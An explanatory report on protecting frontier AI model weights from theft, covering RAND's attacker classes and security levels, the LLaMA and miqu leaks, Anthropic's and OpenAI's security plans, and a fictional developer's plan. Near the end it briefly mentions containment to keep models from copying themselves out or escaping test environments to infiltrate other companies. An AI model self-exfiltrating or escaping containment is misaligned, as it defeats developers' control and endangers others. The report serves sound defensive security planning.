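# Protecting AI model weights: attack surface, layered defences and red-team exercises

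## Model weights, the people who might steal them and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights, and turns the result into a guess at what text comes next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the guesses are good. The developer then stores the weights as files, mostly in data centres, although Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting weights, that some researchers still kept copies on their laptops. The files for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its day, can reach terabytes. Anyone with the files, the right code and enough suitable chips can run the model.

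Weight security means preventing the exfiltration of model weights. Exfiltration is copying protected data out of the environment meant to hold it. Unlike ordinary theft, it leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may not notice.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the economics of stealing a model rather than training one. Later work on the subject has taken much of its vocabulary from this report. To train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, a rival needs thousands of specialised chips running for a year, a vast amount of data and considerable expertise. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody with the finished weights needs only chips to run them and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the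 calculation. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, but even if they were wrong by a wide margin, running stolen weights would still cost far less than training a comparable model.

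The developer also cannot supervise how a stolen copy is used. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but these controls are not part of the weights file. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, similarly observed that local use of models with openly downloadable weights limits the capacity to monitor misuse. Developers do train models to decline dangerous requests, and the weights retain that training, but Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove it.

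A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company resets a stolen password. Whoever holds the file can run the model without contacting the developer, and training a new model does not disable the stolen copy.

### The leaks of 2023 and 2024, and the first promises

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and copies spread by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, with no central server to shut down. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap portable drive. Meta sent takedown requests, and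 one flagged copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, but by then 4chan users were claiming to run the model at home, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Two US senators later wrote to Meta that such models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors", according to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*.

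A model's size may help a little here. The NTIA notes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal notices. This is of little help if the thief is a state with its own data centres.

In the other, milder early case, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in late January 2024. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. Mensch did not demand a takedown but suggested that the poster might consider attribution. RAND counts one known case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to these two leaks. In both, the developer had already given copies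 to outsiders, and Mistral's model leaked without any attack on Mistral's own network.

In July 2023, between the two leaks, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises, as voluntary commitments to the US government (ANSI, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to treating unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who misuses that access or is forced to misuse it. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. They also did not specify whom an "appropriately secure" environment had to keep out, though GovAI's *Putting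 New AI Lab Commitments in Context* mentions warnings from the head of the National Security Agency, among others, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

### Why weights, and not everything else

Stealing a model's weights is different from misusing the model through its public service. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for phishing letters is using the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor the requests and close the account. RAND's study excludes this kind of misuse. However, it treats distillation as a threat to the weights, even though it happens through the public service. In distillation, an attacker asks the service an enormous number of questions and trains an imitation of the model on the answers.

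It concentrates on weights partly because they are valuable and partly because a defender can realistically protect them. The weights are the product of the money spent on chips, data and research. They are also large, so they are harder to move unnoticed than a page of notes. Staff can do most work with a model through an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs without exposing the weights. The architecture is harder to protect because it fits in an engineer's head and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer may not control it.

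That makes weights the most defensible target, though not necessarily the most valuable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that a stolen technique may in some respects be worth more than any single model, since it can improve every later model. But the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to exploit it, whereas a frontier weight file offers "immediate, deployable capability".

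Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding a copy of them has no value. If the model stays closed, the developer still cannot just keep the weights offline, because customers expect service at all hours.

### Removing routes, covering the rest, testing both

The attack surface is every person, copy, interface, program, device and connection through which an attacker could reach the weights. Removing a route that nobody uses eliminates it permanently, so nobody has to remember to secure it. Thiergart argues that more complex systems have a larger attack surface, so defenders should look for complexity to remove.

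Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that the failure of one does not expose the asset. A protection counts as an independent security layer only if it shares no weakness with the others and so still holds when they fail. A jeweller's locked shop door and safe are not independent if the key to the safe hangs behind the counter, because a burglar who gets through the door can then open the safe. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers at the third security level, rising to eight at the fifth.

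A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack on an organisation's people, premises and systems, carried out with a specific goal. For example, a museum director might hire a crew to try to get a particular painting out of the building without telling the night guards, then study how far the crew got. A penetration test is a narrower, authorised search for exploitable flaws in a defined system. AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model to see whether it misbehaves, which is how the 2023 commitments use the term. A company can do a lot of this prompting without learning anything about whether its weights are safe.

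These definitions imply an order of work. Developers first remove the routes they can, because a removed route needs no layers and little watching. They then protect the routes that must stay open with several independent layers. Finally, exercises test both parts of this work, including whether the removed routes are really gone, since one forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine is enough to undermine all the other defences. Excellent software security does not stop a bribed technician, for example, and RAND is firm that strength in one place does not make up for a gap in another.

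### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

The protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Who belongs to it | Matching security level |
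|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no existing tools or access | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones firing at random | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000; own tools | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
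| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major attack infrastructure. Or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people with varied skills; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
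| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years of work; up to $1 billion; access built over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency may run OC4 operations routinely (RAND estimates that the top states can manage more than 100 a year) and reserve OC5 effort for a few targets. A developer therefore has to consider both how capable a state is and how much it wants the model.

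OC3 combines attackers who have little in common, such as a resentful researcher and a ransomware gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. Because OC3 includes insiders, SL2 is not meant to stop them, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The scheme is based on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts; the others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, tampering with equipment, bribery and armed break-ins. A method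 qualified if RAND found a real case of it, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only against criminals and its own staff could overlook them. Classes can also differ in the scale of their resources. For example, RAND scores finding a single zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because its maker does not yet know of it, separately from having access to a large stock of them.

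Each score refers to a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection, so it understates the threat from repeated attempts. If a method works one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The scores are also less precise than a five-point scale suggests, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

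The experts RAND interviewed agreed strongly about SL1 and SL2 but less about the higher levels. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. More interviews would probably not have settled the disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The upper levels therefore have the least public evidence behind them, though they matter most to anyone worried about a foreign state.

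The dollar figures may also be going out of date. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, warned that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. In May 2025, Thiergart gave the example of someone who had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If that kind of skill becomes cheap, an attacker with $10,000 can do more than the OC2 row of the table describes.

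Thiergart also guessed that most frontier developers were then between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, but warned that no company states this publicly. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a first detailed specification for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. RAND now calls the levels WSLs, for weight security levels, to distinguish them from the ISL scale for research secrets. A developer might sensibly aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time.

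A developer that claims to have reached "SL3" may mean that it has achieved the outcome RAND uses to define the level, a system that likely stops OC3 attackers. It may instead mean that it has met RAND's benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that outcome. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls them preliminary. A developer could carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group through a route the list doesn't cover, and another could depart from the list in places and be just as safe. RAND recommends using the benchmark to check whether a company's protection consistently falls short of what experts would expect at that level, which is a more modest use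 than certification.

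## What a security plan has to contain

RAND's benchmarks are lists of measures, but a plan also has to record what those measures protect, from whom, on which machines, and what happens while one of them is missing. Many of the real entries below come from *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an outline of Anthropic's own plan, published when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The invented entries belong to Northmoor, a fictional developer with 500 employees and one frontier model, which cost $300 million to train.

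AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's grade of safeguards against both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. It is not the same as RAND's SL3.

### Assets and copies

Northmoor's model has one trillion parameters, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Engineers can compress them to half a byte each, which shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat, so the inventory has to list the compressed version too.

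| Copy | Place | Size | Who can read the file | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Training cluster | 2 TB | 8 engineers | When the model retires |
| 30 saved states from training | Training cluster | 60 TB | The same 8 engineers | 90 days, except the last three |
| 5 research copies | Research cluster | 10 TB | 40 researchers | End of each project |
| Compressed copies for customers' requests | Two rented data centres | 500 GB each | 6 engineers | Next update |
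| Reseller's copy | A cloud company's premises | 500 GB | Unknown | End of contract |
| Encrypted backup | Separate site | 2 TB | 2 of the 8 engineers, who hold the keys | When the model retires |

The saved states are snapshots that let engineers resume training after a fault. A late snapshot is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Just filling in the table exposes two problems: 40 researchers can read the weight files, compared with eight engineers on the training cluster, and Northmoor does not know how many of the reseller's staff can read them.

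Some inventories cover more than weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also lists research and software, the data going into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which an attacker could use for distillation). It covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. Anthropic confined its ASL-3 security work to the theft of weights and left customer data and other intellectual property to its wider security programme. Northmoor also limits its plan to the theft of weights and says so on the first page, so that nobody later assumes the plan protects against sabotage.

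### Choosing the attacker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective 14 May 2025, lists the attackers that the ASL-3 standard covers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

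A footnote excludes many employees from the threats that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard addresses. It separates "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill, and the standard covers only the basic ones. Anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. An insider whom a state has compromised is also excluded. The standard therefore requires protection against an accountant who would first have to break into those systems, but not against an engineer who works on them every day. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and the definition that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint gives a senior member of the research team as its example, so a developer could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

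Anthropic has controls on staff with access to weights, and said at the launch that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The exclusion means only that Anthropic did not claim those defences were enough.

Anthropic excluded state attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It did not argue that they would fail to steal the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* instead starts from states' strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to keep rivals from having them. Judging by harm and judging by motive can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, because weights that give a state's weapons scientists no new knowledge may still save its AI companies a great deal of money.

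It is worth working out whether a thief would profit from stealing the weights. RAND's OC4 operation costs up to $10 million. If a thief values Northmoor's weights at the $300 million it cost to train them, the operation breaks even when its chance of success reaches 10 ÷ 300, or about 3.3 per cent. If the model will be out of date within a year and is worth only half as much to the thief, the break-even chance rises to 6.7 per cent, which is still low. An OC5 operation at $1 billion would lose money at either valuation even if it were certain to succeed, so a state would need a strategic motive to mount one. This calculation leaves out the diplomatic consequences of getting caught, and a state may not judge the operation in financial terms at all. Still, a developer needs a better reason for leaving OC4 out of its plan than the assumption that nobody would attempt the theft.

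To choose which attackers to plan for, the developer should apply both tests to each class in RAND's table, asking what that class could newly do with the weights and whether the theft would be worth the effort. It should plan for the strongest class for which either answer is worrying. If the developer cannot yet stop that class, the plan should give that as the reason for excluding it. Northmoor's plan covers OC1 to OC3 now, including the 54 employees who can read the weights, and adds OC4 from January 2028. It excludes OC5 because Northmoor does not know how to stop it.

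The list also needs a review date, because AI models are changing what weak attackers can do. When Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups in 2025, it assumed that very few such groups could build new attacks from zero-days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met this threshold.

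These are OpenAI's own evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit Astra's release because of hacking concerns, so a criminal group cannot simply rent its full capability. But Fortune also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model that OpenAI had graded "High" rather than "Critical", had already been involved in that summer's breach of Hugging Face. If ordinary criminals obtain a model like Astra, by theft or because a developer publishes one, the number of non-state groups with zero-days will rise above the current ten or so. Attackers could then use one developer's stolen weights to help break into other developers. Northmoor reviews its attacker list every six months, and immediately if anyone releases a model of Astra's grade without restrictions.

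### The environments the plan covers

RAND's 2024 report examined weights in five settings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as training, research, internal deployment, a public interface and deployment on a customer's premises. A plan needs an entry for each, because a control that causes no disruption in one setting can stop work in another. Northmoor's training cluster runs a few dozen known programs, so allowlisting (permitting only named, approved software to run) is easy there. It would get in the way of Northmoor's researchers, who write new code every day. The main entry for them is a June deadline, by which 30 of the 40 will work through an interface and lose their access to the weight files. Staff who only use the model for their own work never needed the files. The public service has to accept requests from strangers at any hour, so its entry deals mostly with the machines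 between those requests and the weights.

Partner premises are the hardest entry to fill in because someone else employs the people and owns the machines. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how every relevant model would meet the standard, even in a partner's environment. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, protection against insiders and penetration testing. The developer still has to check whether the partner applies them. Mistral's early model leaked through a customer with early access, so Northmoor treats its reseller as a separate attack route. Its contract requires the reseller to name everyone who can read the file and to let Northmoor's own testers onto the premises. Outside evaluators need an entry too. OpenAI promised its testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work, which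 is weaker than making the controls a condition of access.

### Controls for each route, with evidence

Anthropic worked from six attack vectors. Four are ways of getting in: staff devices, suppliers, physical attacks (in which it includes coercing employees) and cloud systems. The other two are widening access once inside and carrying the data out. Anthropic says it used red-team exercises to find controls it had overlooked. Northmoor uses the same six vectors and adds two columns that a public document would normally leave out.

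| Route | Main control | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff devices | Allowlisting | Testers tried unapproved programs on 50 laptops; all 50 blocked them | 12 researchers have exemptions |
| Suppliers | Signed code; checks on outside software | Monthly rebuild from source matches the program in use | No check on the software inside network equipment |
| Offices and coercion | Locked zones; a confidential line for staff under pressure | Yearly attempted break-in | Shared lift lobby |
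| Cloud systems | Weekly scan for faulty settings | Median time from fault to repair: six days | No scans at the reseller |
| Widening limited access | Two-party authorisation, lapsing after four hours | Auditor sampled 60 approvals and found none faulty | Approvers often sit in the requester's team |
| Carrying data out | Outbound data cap | Attempted transfer of a dummy file as large as the weights | No cap yet on the research cluster |

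Two-party authorisation is a technically enforced rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. An outbound data cap limits how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time.

Arranging controls by route reveals gaps that a total count hides. Anthropic cites more than 100 security controls, but that total does not show how many cover each route. Staffing figures are similarly limited because they measure effort and only indirectly indicate how hard the weights are to steal. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees in security and related roles, and it reported 5.2 per cent at launch. At Northmoor, 5.2 per cent would be 26 people.

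The evidence column should therefore contain results wherever possible. The ASL-3 standard calls for independent checks of the threat assessment, sample audits of whether controls work as designed, and broad tests by respected outside red-teamers. Even a clean audit sample is limited evidence. If 5 per cent of approvals at Northmoor were faulty, a random sample of 60 would still contain no faulty ones with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. A clean sample of 60 is decent evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of approvals are faulty, but it cannot support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent are, and one faulty approval may be enough for a thief to steal the weights.

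A security plan can draw on existing catalogues of threats and controls. Anthropic cites MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, for mapping threats. It also cites Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. NIST has also drafted guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which analyses where their security falls short, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Anthropic also reported several certificates, including ISO 27001, the common international standard for managing information security. Such a certificate helps show that a company runs an orderly security programme, but it doesn't specify which attackers the programme would stop.

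### The capability that triggers more protection

A security plan has to state the conditions under which it must be replaced. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a model that exceeds a certain capability triggers stricter safeguards. The 2025 policy required ASL-3 security for any model that could either significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

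Evaluators often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's rule was to assume it had unless testing could show otherwise, so the company launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having decided whether the model needed them.

The larger difficulty is that security upgrades can take much longer than pausing work. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra after evaluations "over the past few days", announced stricter controls the next day and paused the internal work that did not yet meet them. A company cannot construct a secure building that quickly. Suppose Northmoor tests its models every six months and needs 18 months to move from SL3 to SL4. It has to start the move when a model shows a capability that it expects to appear three rounds of tests before the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar early checkpoint, which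 a model reached when it could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model reached that checkpoint, the company aimed to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 security standard before the full research threshold was reached. Northmoor sets a similar checkpoint for SL4 and gives the head of security the power to declare that a model has reached it.

### Exceptions, an owner and the remaining risk

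No security plan is complete when it takes effect. After activating ASL-3, Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Each exception needs a reason, a substitute control, a named person and an end date. Exemptions also need to be measured as a share of the people who can read the weights, not of all staff. At Northmoor, 12 researchers are exempt from allowlisting. They are 2.4 per cent of staff, so a chart for the board would show 97.6 per cent of employees covered, but they are 30 per cent of the 40 researchers who can read the weights.

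The 2025 policy also specified what Anthropic would do if it could not meet ASL-3 in time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated single-purpose network. If no interim measure sufficed, Anthropic would delete the weights. A fallback plan like this matters most when a launch date arrives before a control is finished, because people are then most inclined to improvise. The two officers also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year, and staff could report breaches anonymously.

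The plan also has to state the remaining risk that the developer accepts. Northmoor's head of security estimates a 3 per cent chance each year that an attacker in scope will steal the weights, which comes to 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7 per cent, over the model's three-year life. The 3 per cent is a judgement based on little data, but the board can reject the resulting figure more easily than a phrase like "robust protection". For OC4 attackers, the plan gives no number. It states only that an attack "would probably succeed", and the chief executive has signed that statement.

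### The companies' plans as they stand

| Plan | Attacker | Trigger | If the measures are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Named: mostly non-state groups; excludes targeted state attacks and staff with access to weights | Help with CBRN weapons; automation of an entry-level researcher | Interim measures or deletion of the weights; no training of comparable models |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Named mainly in recommendations to the whole industry, up to top-tier states | Weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Public goals and reports; no unconditional promise to pause |
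| OpenAI, requirements for Astra (August 2026) | None named | Critical cyber capability that OpenAI cannot rule out | Pause of the internal activities concerned |
| SL5 draft (March 2026) | Named: OC5 | Each developer sets its own threshold | Left to the developer |

Anthropic's text has changed the most. The first version, in September 2023, covered containment, which included stopping a model from copying itself out of the company. The ASL-3 security standard of May 2025 covered only theft. That year's policy also referred to a future ASL-4 security standard, which would protect weights from state-level attackers. The policy required at least that standard for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic expected to require it for models that substantially helped state weapons programmes.

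Version 3, of February 2026, replaced that structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July revision, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now one of the industry recommendations. In its own plans, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help a well-resourced team create novel chemical or biological weapons. For models that automate research, it promises ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats. These programmes of work do not commit Anthropic to stopping a named attacker by a given date.

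The company gives competition as its reason, arguing that if one developer stops to build its defences while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection will set the pace. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that it did not lower any existing safeguard. The argument is weaker for theft than for other risks. A developer that stays ahead of its rivals with defences that a state can defeat may be doing that state's research for it, and its lead is worth little if others can copy it. But if SL4 would slow a company badly and nobody else adopts it, a developer that promised to reach it alone might abandon the promise in its first difficult quarter. Anthropic keeps some commitments that take effect if competitors make matching ones. It also suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another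 as threats to their weights.

One of the 2026 triggers may fire late. Anthropic will treat the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if two years of AI progress happen in one for reasons that probably involve automation. If chips and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement and a doubled year brings 9 × 9, or 81-fold. By the time a company can observe that, it has little time left to build anything. Anthropic may also act when it expects acceleration, and it concedes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

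OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that matches precautions to a model's risks. For Astra, OpenAI's August announcement lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of weights, more monitoring, and sandboxed execution, which confines a program so it cannot affect anything outside it. The list does not include the attackers these measures are meant to stop, so a reader cannot tell whether the encryption should hold against a thief with a stolen password or a state with an insider at the company, which would require quite different systems.

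Much of the list makes more sense as protection against the model itself. OpenAI wanted test environments from which its AIs "cannot escape and infiltrate other companies", as Fortune put it, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as one reason for strengthening containment throughout training. Restricted networks also slow human thieves. OpenAI also made stopping the default for any activity that failed the new requirements, a step that many longer plans avoid.

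In a review of its policy, Anthropic credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, according to Blockchain News. If companies copy the structure of one another's frameworks, they can copy good ideas but just as easily copy omissions, such as a type of attacker left out of the original.

### What SL5 would demand, and by when

A plan for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, has to start years before the threat arrives. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers only requirements with long lead times, including a network with no outside connections, a physical limit on data leaving the weights' enclosure, shielded buildings, chips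 that can hide their contents from their host machines, and five tiers of staff vetting. Later revisions will add the remaining controls from existing US government baselines. The acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a disclaimer that being listed does not mean endorsement.

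Northmoor's schedule is tight. To have SL5 in force on 1 January 2029, it must decide by July 2028 and have its building ready by the same month. If a shielded building takes two years, construction had to start by July 2026, four months after the draft appeared. Chips take even longer, because their makers need years to add security features. The draft's main use case, a company close to fully automating AI research, may arise before these defences are ready. The task force cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

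People disagree about whether anyone can reach SL5. RAND's 2024 report judged that nobody yet could. It added that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, a passage Blockchain News quotes from Anthropic's citation of the report. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for IFP, so he apparently thinks money and government support could remove the obstacle.

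Sceptics doubt that any system in daily use can keep out a determined state. They point out that a security level measures how well an organisation enforces its rules, and that perfect enforcement doesn't help if the rules contain a gap nobody noticed. A working AI company must also keep hiring people, taking in data and updating software.

The draft concedes part of this. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government powers, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. If the links cannot, training a model across several sites may become impractical. The draft also describes the best available methods for detecting malicious content in incoming data as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

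The dispute is hard to settle by experiment. No company can hire a red team with the resources of an OC5 operation, so a claim to SL5 will rest on tests of separate parts and an argument that connects them. RAND's definition accommodates this because it requires only that a system "could plausibly" thwart such operations. A developer could make the claim more precise by attaching a probability and a period, for example that a state's top-priority attempt would fail at least eight times in ten over two years. People could still disagree with the number, but they would be assessing the same claim. A long-lead investment can be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right about OC5, because many of the same measures would also obstruct OC4 operations, which are far more numerous.

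### A separate plan for research ideas

Northmoor's inventory leaves out what its researchers know, because almost every part of the plan above relies on weights being large files in a few places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what changes when the asset is an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and gathered judgements from 20 experts, ten in person and ten remotely. They then compared how feasible each attack seemed with how well defences might counter it.

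From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A rival that steals a year's worth of techniques could therefore match a model's performance with about a third of the computing power, if it has the engineers to apply them.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 for weights. The six additions include strangers coaxing information out of employees in conversation, people looking over someone's shoulder, and former employees remembering what they learned. A cap on outbound data can't stop any of these, because a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. The experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed passwords, faulty settings and former employees, because these rely on the defender's mistakes and need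 little skill.

Compartments take over the role that file size plays for weights. The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, divide knowledge ever more strictly:

- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- ISL3 brings formal compartments with code names, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements.
- ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption and adds travel rules and mandatory reporting of relationships.
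- At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the benchmark even includes living quarters on site.

The experts largely agreed that strict limits on what teams share would improve security but hinder research, which often advances when somebody combines ideas from different teams. They disagreed about whether protecting the ideas was worth the harm to research. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity also doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, while most of those from intelligence work considered such measures essential for defending against states.

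The study leaves each company to decide which ideas to guard, but lists properties to consider: how compact the idea is, how many people need it, where it exists, whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour, how widely it applies and how long it will stay valuable. Northmoor assesses its techniques against these properties. A recipe for cleaning training data takes three sentences to explain, and 60 people use it, but competitors will probably find it within months, so ISL2 is enough. A new training method that only nine people understand, and that should stay useful for several generations of models, goes into a compartment at ISL3.

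## Reducing the attack surface

A developer has to defend every route to the weights, because a thief needs only one that works. Northmoor can reduce the number of routes in five steps. It finds its copies of the weights and brings them together, cuts the number of people with access, replaces most file access with narrow interfaces, removes unneeded software and connections from the machines that hold the weights, and isolates what is left. Each step makes the next one easier. Northmoor can't restrict access to a copy it doesn't know about, or strip down its research cluster while 40 researchers still run their own code there on the raw files.

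### Finding and centralising the copies

RAND's benchmarks start to control copies at SL2. The weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or search the network for them regularly. Researchers may still make copies, as long as every copy gets the same protection. At SL3, the developer must keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each additional full copy.

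Spare copies of model weights are easy to overlook. RAND mentions backups, saved states left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. Two of its examples from other fields show that thieves can take copied data without defeating the protections around the main database. Uber kept backups of user data in an environment less secure than its main systems, and attackers exploited it. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. RAND also cites several companies that threw out old hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

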